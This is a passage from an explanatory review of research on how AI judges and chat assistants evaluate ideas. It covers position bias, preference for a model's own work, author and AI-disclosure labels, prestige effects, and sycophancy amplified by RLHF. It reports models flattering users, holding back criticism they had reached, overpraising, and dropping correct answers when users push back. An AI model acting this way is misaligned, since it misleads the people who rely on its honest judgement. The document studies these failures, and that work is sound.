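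If wording mainly moves the threshold, a person who has verdicts on many items can correct the threshold afterwards without changing the prompt. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, rate ICLR abstracts from 1 to 10. It rated 97% of them between 6 and 8. With 6 as the pass mark, it flagged only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Huang and Zhou then took all 11,513 scored submissions from that year and moved the pass mark until the model rejected 59.5% of them, the share that reviewers had scored below 6. The model's agreement with the reviewers, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.112, which showed some ability, though not much. Guo's test with the two Opus versions showed that stating the target rate in the prompt does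 not replace this correction.

Improving a model's sensitivity seems to take more than an instruction. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) trained models further and studied a different decision, whether a model should act in a given situation. One kind of training shifted the criterion in four models with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

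### How far to trust the labels

All these rates depend on labels from reviewers who had seen the results. Those reviewers may have overlooked a gap in a plan because the experiments worked, or judged a good plan weak because it was poorly executed. Their scores were also noisy. Huang and Zhou estimate that, for ICLR 2025, differences between papers account for only about a third of the variation in individual reviewers' overall scores, rising to about two thirds when the four or so reviews of each paper are averaged. SoundnessBench reduces the noise by keeping only papers on which the reviewers agreed. It also leaves out the middling cases, which are presumably the hardest, so the models failed on what should have been the easier part of the task.

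The 327 fresh judgements show how much the full papers matter. The percentages published for this subset imply that the experts agreed with the reviewers on 260 proposals, or 80%. Most of the disagreement was in one direction:

| | Expert: sound | Expert: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 |

The experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals whose papers the reviewers had found sound. Good results may have reassured the reviewers, or the experts may have been stricter. Scoring the models against the experts' labels instead of the reviewers' barely improves their results. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the experts called unsound and about 91% of those that the experts called sound, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Under the strict prompt, the ratio was 2.2.

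The same table allows a rough comparison between people and models. Experts approved 58% of the proposals that the reviewers' labels marked as sound and 8% of those marked as unsound, a likelihood ratio of about 7. The models' averages on these 327 proposals give a ratio of 1.3 under the standard prompt and 1.7 under the strict one. The experts read the same plans as the models, so the missing results cannot be the whole reason the models did badly. Only one expert judged each proposal, so we don't know how often two would have agreed, and some experts may have recognised papers from their own field.

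Errors in the labels could also explain the rejections under the strict prompt, if the models had found real flaws in papers that reviewers wrongly thought sound. The researchers checked this with the papers that had passed further selection at ICLR for a talk or a special mention. With the strict prompt, the models rejected 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all the sound proposals, so they were rejecting good work.

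### Which of two ideas comes first

Strictness doesn't matter in tournaments such as Co-Scientist's, where the judge chooses between two ideas. But one idea has to come first in the prompt, and the order can affect the choice.

In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which two research proposals are presented affects a model's verdict. Four models each wrote a proposal for each of 200 small groups of related papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the proposals in pairs, once in each order. In 250 of the 1,200 pairs (21%), the winner changed with the order or the judge declared a tie at least once. The same was true of 220 pairs with a second judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Verdicts were least stable when the proposals were closely matched. When the proposals came from the two strongest models, 72 of 200 comparisons were unstable, compared with 16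 of 200 between the strongest and the weakest.

Some of those changes may have been chance variation between runs. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ruled this out for four small open models by removing the randomness from their answers. When they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed. When they swapped the order, between 19 and 47 changed, depending on the model. If a verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so the model is right exactly half the time on those comparisons. The verdicts that stayed the same were not reliably right either, matching the reference answer in only 60% to 69% of cases.

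Larger models often favour one position less, though not reliably. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges compare chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. It differed by a factor of about 60 between two Google models of the same generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, so a simple rerun would not have exposed the bias. An average gap near zero can also mislead, because a judge may favour the first position in some pairs and the second in others, and these biases can cancel out.

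The layout of the prompt can affect which position a judge favours. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to choose between two summaries, nearly equal in length, of the same newspaper article. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the preferred one in 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Most judges therefore preferred the second summary when the article came at the end of the prompt and the first when it came at the beginning.

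Zarei and colleagues think that the order of the summaries decides the verdict when the judge finds little difference in quality but the prompt still requires a winner. Consistent with this, they reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting the judges answer "equal" and having them assess the summaries criterion by criterion before choosing.

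## Does it matter whose idea the model is told it is?

A proposal's stated author is part of its framing, like its position in the prompt. Researchers test whether the stated author affects a model's verdict by giving the model the same text several times and changing only who is said to have written it. Any difference in verdicts larger than the usual variation between runs must come from that change.

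### "Your own" and "another language model"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge material that contained none of their own writing. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and did so 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had chosen them. For each judge, the researchers picked 40 pairs of sets with almost equal scores from that judge, one set its own and the other from another model. The judge rated each of these sets again, once under the label "your own selection" and once under the label "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

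A set scored 0.43 points higher on average with the "your own" label than with the other label, whether or not the label was true. The table shows how much each label changed each judge's scores compared with no label.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
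| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges favoured work labelled "your own". Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work it was told was its own, GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to work it was told was someone else's, and six judges did both.

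The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had put into a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Actual authorship had no significant effect on any rating. The design partly explains this, because the researchers again paired proposals that the judge had rated about equally without labels, which removes most of any preference the judge shows for its own work when it doesn't know the author.

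### A preference for its own style

A judge may favour its own model's work even when the work is unlabelled, perhaps because the writing is familiar. Researchers call this self-preference, and a simple comparison of scores can exaggerate it. In Chae and colleagues' unlabelled round, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

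Because the models had only selected sentences, that test could not detect a preference for their own prose. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, measured the effects of style and label separately on 90 texts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had written to the same 30 briefs. He asked the judges to rate writing quality from 0 to 10 and adjusted the ratings for text quality and judge severity. With no author named, Gemini 4 Argon rated texts from its own family 0.55 points higher than expected and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.34 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own family's texts 0.28 lower. He then changed the filename given in the prompt. When the filename on a judge's own family's texts named that family instead of a rival, the rating rose by 0.16 points for Gemini 4 Argon and about 0.02 for the other two, so the text mattered much more than the label for these judges.

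The effect of a label on a single document can be larger than the average effect. Popov also tested four documents that he had written, with 152 ratings for each combination of judge, document and filename. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave his answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points more when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival. The same change lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 points. The label's effect also depended on how the model received the text. When Popov uploaded the exam answer instead of pasting it into the prompt, the Claude label lowered its score slightly compared with no label.

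Some of the apparent preference for machine-made ideas is a preference for detail. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,813 unusual uses for a shoe or a fork, suggested by 81 students and by ChatGPT-4o. Two trained human raters found ChatGPT-4o's ideas less original than those of the more creative half of the students and slightly more original than those of the other half. Three automatic raters, ChatGPT-4o itself and two systems trained on human ratings of such ideas (OCSAI and CLAUS), rated ChatGPT-4o's ideas more original than those of either half.

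The researchers then cut each idea down to its core. One example, from earlier work, describes a portable Zen garden with sand, pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. After the cut, only "Portable Zen Garden" remains. The table gives the average originality scores, from 1 to 5, before and after the cut.

| Rater | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
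| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 → 2.06 | 3.07 → 2.78 | 2.37 → 2.04 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 → 3.02 | 3.09 → 3.10 | 2.96 → 2.95 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 → 2.77 | 2.70 → 2.80 | 2.62 → 2.46 |

All three raters now put the more creative students ahead, though OCSAI's margin is small enough to be chance. The comparison favours the students a little, because it sets those each rater scored highest against all of the machine's ideas. CLAUS and OCSAI still rated the machine above the less creative students. But ChatGPT-4o's ratings of its own ideas fell by 1.43 points when the descriptions were removed, while its ratings of the students' ideas fell by only about 0.3. Someone who has a chatbot expand a one-line idea before asking for a rating may therefore get a higher score for the same idea. Detail can also be original, but the human raters preferred the more creative students even after reading the full descriptions.

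### Saying that AI did the work

Model judges may favor machine-written prose and still score a text lower when its label credits a machine. In Popov's test with 90 texts, all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named a chatbot than when it named a person.

This matters for authors because conferences now ask them how they used AI. ICLR has made a section on it compulsory for 2027. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested nine versions of this section in 150 submissions, changing nothing else in the papers. One version reported no AI use, and others reported help with writing, code or research. In the "agent" version, AI had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed each step, and three variants of this version named the model. In the "AI author" version, AI had done everything.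 Six AI reviewers rated the papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, producing 23,652 reviews. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text.

The table shows the average change in rating compared with the statement that no AI was used. The last column is for cases where the model had to write a review before giving its rating.

| Reviewer | Writing help | Agent | AI author | AI author, review first |
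|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings, and the results make an average penalty of more than 0.21 points unlikely. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings of Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All six reviewers gave lower ratings with the AI author statement. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off more than four points when it gave only a rating but half a point when it wrote a review first, perhaps because its own comments then outweighed the statement. Leysen and colleagues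 used only one wording for each level of AI use, so they can't tell which part of a statement caused a penalty. For instance, the AI author statement is the only one reporting AI use that doesn't say the authors take responsibility for the content.

### From a small penalty to a rejection

How much a penalty of a tenth of a point affects decisions depends on how many papers lie close to the cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer rates every paper and the best-rated 27.4% are accepted. They added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time, while all the others still reported no AI use. A second review can also lead to a rejection by chance, so they subtracted the rejections that re-reviewing alone would cause. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the statement caused a further 8% to 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected. For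 the other three, the figure was at most 4%.

The same reviews from Jev can produce a much larger effect. Suppose Jev gives a paper an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely rating is 8, and the expected rating, which weights each rating by its probability, is 7.2. If the agent statement changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the most likely rating is still 8, but the expected rating falls to 7.1. With a cut-off of 7.15, this change would lead to rejection if the expected rating were used, but would not affect the decision if the most likely rating were used.

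Jev's expected rating fell for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average, and many accepted papers were just above the cut-off. Based on the expected rating, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 77 percentage points higher with the statement than with re-reviewing alone. Based on the most likely rating, it was 13 points higher.

How the penalty is spread across papers also matters. An average loss of 0.2 points can mean that every paper loses 0.2 or that one paper in ten loses a full step of two points. On a coarse scale, most papers keep their rating, but the rest fall a long way. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average penalty was less than half of Gemini 4 Argon's (0.19 against 0.48), yet the share of accepted papers that kept their place fell by about as much (18 and 16 percentage points). If every paper carried the same statement and lost the same amount, the ranking wouldn't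 change. That is far from the case at present, since only 24 of the 160 real statements that the researchers read reported work by an AI agent.

### Famous authors, unknown authors and nationality

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 330 economics papers. Three of the models rated the same paper higher under the name of a top male economist or an elite institution than with no name. Human reviewers also respond strongly to a famous name. The paper describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) with a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior author's name, 65.4% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 22.6% of those who saw the laureate's.

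Newer models mostly show the same tendency. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 600 ICLR papers with different descriptions of the author. All except GPT-5.6 Sol rated a paper higher on average, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, when the author was described as a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than as little known. Claude Opus 5's increase was 0.5 points. Ratings come in steps of two, so this is equivalent to one paper in four moving up a step.

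Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found that the effect can be invisible in the final ratings. They tested nine older models on 252 papers attributed to highly ranked or lower-ranked universities. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the same whole-number rating in 94% of comparisons, but its expected rating was higher for the highly ranked university in 69% and lower in 27%. The researchers call this a hidden bias. A difference of 0.01 points was enough to count, so these percentages don't show how large the preference is.

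Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found almost no effect of institutional prestige. Two open models scored 165 ICLR papers, and their average scores differed by no more than 0.06 points between prestigious and obscure institutions. But when given only the text, both models also gave clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts nearly the same average, between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, while human averages for these groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Scores that barely respond to quality may not respond to prestige either. The obscure institutions were also invented, so they had no reputation that could affect the scores.

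The stated nationality of a statement's author can have a much larger effect on political questions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements that the models had written on 24 social and political topics. Each statement appeared under ten attributions. With no source named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judging model and writing model. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, by 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations.

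In one case, Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was judging whether the view suited the speaker. Effects this large may be limited to political topics. On Popov's four non-political documents, using the name Chen instead of Sergey lowered two judges' scores by about 0.05 points and did not change the third's.

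### When authorship is evidence

None of this proves that a judge should ignore the author. People who have done sound work before are probably more likely to do it again, and a reviewer can't check some things, such as whether the data are genuine. A team's experience is also relevant to whether it can carry out a plan. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, argue that the author's university carried no information in their audit because the papers were identical. That is true only because the researchers had assigned the universities at random, and the model had no access to that fact. Such experiments show that a judge uses the label, but they don't show whether it should.

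The defence fails if the judge's assumptions about authors are wrong. Howell and colleagues had a related model generate CVs for the fictional authors in their audit, and the CVs listed tenure far more often for those at prestigious universities. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

It also fails if the text can settle the question. For example, a reviewer can see whether a proposal has a control group without knowing who wrote it. Leysen and colleagues accept that a reviewer may doubt experiments run by an AI agent, but they argue that the reviewer should then check the evidence, code and data more closely. Their AI reviewers instead lowered the rating without checking anything.

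Even when a judge's beliefs about authors are accurate, they can mislead someone who reads its verdict and already knows who the author is. Suppose 30% of an established researcher's proposals are sound, and an editor knows this. A judge that doesn't see the name approves 90% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones, so its approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 30% to 56%. If seeing the name raises those approval rates to 95% and 60%, approval raises the probability only to 40%. An editor who still takes approval to mean a 56% probability is counting the author's reputation twice.

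In a chat, the model usually has only the user's word for who the author is, and anyone can claim 100,000 citations. A user who presents an idea as their own also hints at which answer they would like.

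## What changes when the model can tell what the user hopes to hear?

Someone who asks a chatbot about an idea usually reveals the answer they hope for. They write "my theory", mention the months they have spent on it, or ask "This could work, couldn't it?" A sycophantic model shifts its verdict towards that answer, partly because of its training.

### How training can reward agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of replies. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give replies scores that predict those choices. The usual formula is

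P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If people prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing reply scores 0.41 points more, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. Finally, the developers tune the language model to produce high-scoring replies without straying too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this last step. Under ideal tuning, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

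starting probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures how hard the developers push for a high score.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the untuned model agrees with it 30% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores 0.41 points more than every correcting one, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. At β = 5, the tuned model agrees 76% of the time, so the people's mild preference has become a strong tendency in the model. If the untuned model agreed 1% of the time, the tuned model would agree only 7% of the time. Tuning therefore increases agreement most when the untuned model could have gone either way, as is often the case when it judges the merit of a new idea.

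Tuning can make agreement more common even if the reward model usually scores agreeing replies lower than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3 because it is unusually eloquent. The agreeing replies average 0.3, but at β = 2 their average weight, e^(2 × score), is 41, compared with 7 for the corrections. This happens because hard tuning gives most of the weight to the few best-scoring replies.

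In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that it had weighted short-term preferences too heavily in training.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the preference in the human choices is real but small. They had a model grade how much each reply in three public datasets agreed with the user's claims, then checked which replies people had preferred.

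| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was not a mistake, because many of the users' claims were true. When the claims were invalid and concerned morals and relationships, people chose the more agreeable reply over the less agreeable one by a margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but chose it slightly less often in Community Alignment.

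These figures weaken the simple story in which people teach models to flatter, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude, but a 59% preference is about the size that led to 76% agreement in the example above. The researchers also raise the possibility that a reward model learns from the true claims that agreement itself earns a high score. They did not train a model on the choices they measured, so the size of the resulting effect is unknown.

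Developers can also have a model compare replies. In a second experiment, the researchers chose 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading scheme for each. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each scheme and under one for the value's opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the chosen values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites. The gap is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas the direction varied for 20 values picked at random.

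### Stating an opinion

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) contains the classic test of sycophancy in feedback. An assistant commented on the same text after the user said that they liked it, disliked it or had written it. All five assistants tested showed sycophancy across four tasks, including this one.

Feedback on a text has no single correct answer, so later researchers turned to factual questions, where they can count errors. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 such questions to 14 models with freely downloadable weights. They added a correct or an incorrect suggestion in 21 wordings. With no suggestion, the models answered about 57% of the questions correctly. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy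 to 28% when X was wrong. The next most damaging attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field and lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Accuracy varied by at most two points within each group of wordings about the user's expertise, authority over the model or expectations of it. A user who claimed to be an expert had about as much influence as one who claimed not to be. An opinion that the user was "not very sure" of had the least influence.

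The strong effect of "we" calls for some caution because, as Seo and colleagues point out, "What do we think?" may prompt the model to complete a scenario in which the answer is already settled. Still, people do talk this way after developing an idea with a chatbot for several evenings, when they have started to call it "our theory".

The models also yielded to wrong suggestions more often on hard questions, as the analysis of RLHF would predict. A wrong suggestion made the tested models abandon a correct answer 11% of the time on science questions that three reference models had all answered correctly, and 47% of the time on those that none of the three had answered correctly. Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better.

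### Judging the user's own conduct

Judging a user's conduct is closer to judging their ideas, because the model has to criticise something of the user's own. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first evaluated each post as an unnamed narrator's story, then received it as an ordinary message from the user.

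When the models had found the narrator at fault, they often left that judgement out of their reply to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 27.7% of these posts, GPT-5 for 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B for 46.3%. When their first verdict had favoured the narrator, they rarely found the user at fault, doing so for 0%, 3.5% and 4.0% of those posts respectively. In one example, a juror recognised the defendant as someone he had disliked at college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when the juror was presented as a narrator, but when he was presented as the user, it told him that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

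The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of ownership. The first version asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so some models may have withheld criticism because nobody had asked for it. The result still gives some support to the advice to hide one's authorship.

A second comparison avoids this problem because it changed only what the models were told about the user's mood. Telling them that the user had been feeling lonely raised the share of withheld criticisms by a further 12.9 percentage points on average. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 17 and 25 points, depending on the emotion.

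With 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, negative moods mainly made the models avoid taking a position rather than switch from disagreement to agreement. For instance, they would move the discussion to a broader, less controversial theme. Someone who wants a verdict on their idea can easily mistake such a reply for approval.

### Praise

A model can also flatter a user without agreeing with anything. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far praise exceeds what the user has earned. The better a contribution is than one would expect from that user, the more praise it warrants, so warm praise for a simple sum is fitting for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The researchers fitted the exact relationship to their own judgements of 1,000 replies. Two experienced schoolteachers, who received only a definition of praise, agreed fairly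 well with the resulting measure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 12.0% of its replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.1% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 0.3% of answers to chemistry questions but 41.9% of answers to moral dilemmas, and GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of the latter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found "a poetic, contemplative quality" in the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance". Research ideas and business plans are more like the moral dilemmas than the chemistry questions because the model has no correct answer to check them against.

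The amount of praise is also a poor guide to the quality of the contribution. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies by how much praise the user had earned. Between the bottom tenth and the top tenth, earned praise rose about two hundredfold, from 0.04 to 8.12 on their scale, but the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

Adding "What do you think?" to the same message raised the rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the excessive praise consisted of calling ordinary contributions insightful, nuanced or original, which is what someone with a new theory hopes to hear.

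### What the model remembers

A user may reveal what they hope to hear long before they ask for a verdict. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile based on that history, like the notes that chatbots with a memory feature keep. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

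| Model | Sycophantic with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

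For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations unrelated to the student, so length alone can matter.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before their message made every model agree inappropriately more often. The increase averaged 7.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The user's attitude towards criticism made a bigger difference than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared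 with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

A cautious user may challenge the model after it has answered. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much such a challenge reveals. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and found cases where two models disagreed. In some trials, a user then proposed the rival answer in a follow-up message. In others, the model saw both answers side by side in a new request and chose the better one.

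The table shows averages over the eight models. The last column is the third column divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a change of mind as evidence that the first answer was wrong.

| How the rival answer appeared | Model gave up a correct answer | Model gave up a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 1.8 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 1.5 |
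| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 1.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 1.2 |

Seven of the eight models yielded more often to the full reasoning when it came in a follow-up than when it was presented side by side with their own answer. GPT-4o Mini did the reverse. The most persuasive challenge was an assertion, without any reasoning, that the answer "should be" something else. It overturned right answers almost as often as wrong ones, so a change of mind after it is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. Standing by the answer is better evidence that it was right, because models did so for 24% of their correct answers and 7% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 3.4.

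These ratios overstate how useful it is to challenge a model, because in this experiment the rival answer was always right when the model's was wrong, which real users can't count on. The "Are you sure?" in the table also names an alternative, unlike the everyday question. Kim and Khashabi cite earlier work by Laban and colleagues (2024) in which disagreement without any argument always lowered the models' overall accuracy.

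A user who asks "Are you sure?" about their own idea can push the model's verdict in either direction. After a harsh verdict, the question sounds like disappointment, and a sycophantic model will soften its judgement. After weeks of enthusiastic conversation, it can sound like a request for reassurance. Either way, the question gives the model nothing new to judge the idea by. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session instead.

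A new session helps less if the request again reveals what the user believes. Jain and colleagues describe a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models agreed more often with an opinion stated in the user's first message than with one raised later as an objection.

### What changed for Allan Brooks

The case of Allan Brooks and his mathematical theory combined most of these pressures. He had a visible stake in the answer, the conversation was extremely long, and he repeatedly asked for a reality check from the same chatbot that had been praising the theory all along. This happened even though OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic version of GPT-4o the month before.

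When Brooks took the theory to Gemini, he was using another company's model, and one that had written none of the earlier praise. Gemini received only what he chose to tell it about the ChatGPT conversation. His experience alone cannot show which of these differences mattered more. Testing that would require giving Gemini the full ChatGPT conversation to continue, and giving ChatGPT the theory in an empty session.

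The experiments above suggest that the empty session mattered at least somewhat, since most of the models became more agreeable when given a user's history or profile. But if the memory feature is on, a new chat may begin with a note that the user has been working on a revolutionary theory, and for three of the models Jain and colleagues tested, a short profile was worse than the full history. A person in Brooks's position would need to switch memory off and describe the theory without saying whose it is or what they hope.

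### When the user's opinion is evidence

A model is sometimes right to move towards the user's view, because users often have information that the model lacks. If a nurse says that a dose looks too high, the model should take the warning seriously even before she gives her reasons. A model that never changed its answer would also be useless, because it could not take such information into account.

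Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, support this objection with experiments on four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took questions the models could answer and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, the models mostly followed the source. The user's claim had about the same effect when the models expected only an independent grader to see their answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were trying to please the user.

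The models that resisted users more also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Another experiment took two small open models, each with billions of internal numbers, and set to zero the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works.

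The objection is convincing for factual claims. It is weaker for praise, since Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that flattering feedback depends on the same parts of the model. It is weaker still for a user's stated belief in their own idea. Suppose that 95% of people with a sound idea say they believe in it, and so do 90% of people with an unsound one. Saying so then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so rational updating would raise a 10% chance that the idea is sound to about 10.5%. Doubt would count for more, lowering the chance to about 5%. Even a justified shift in the model's judgement gives the user no confirmation, because it reflects only their own opinion, which they already knew.

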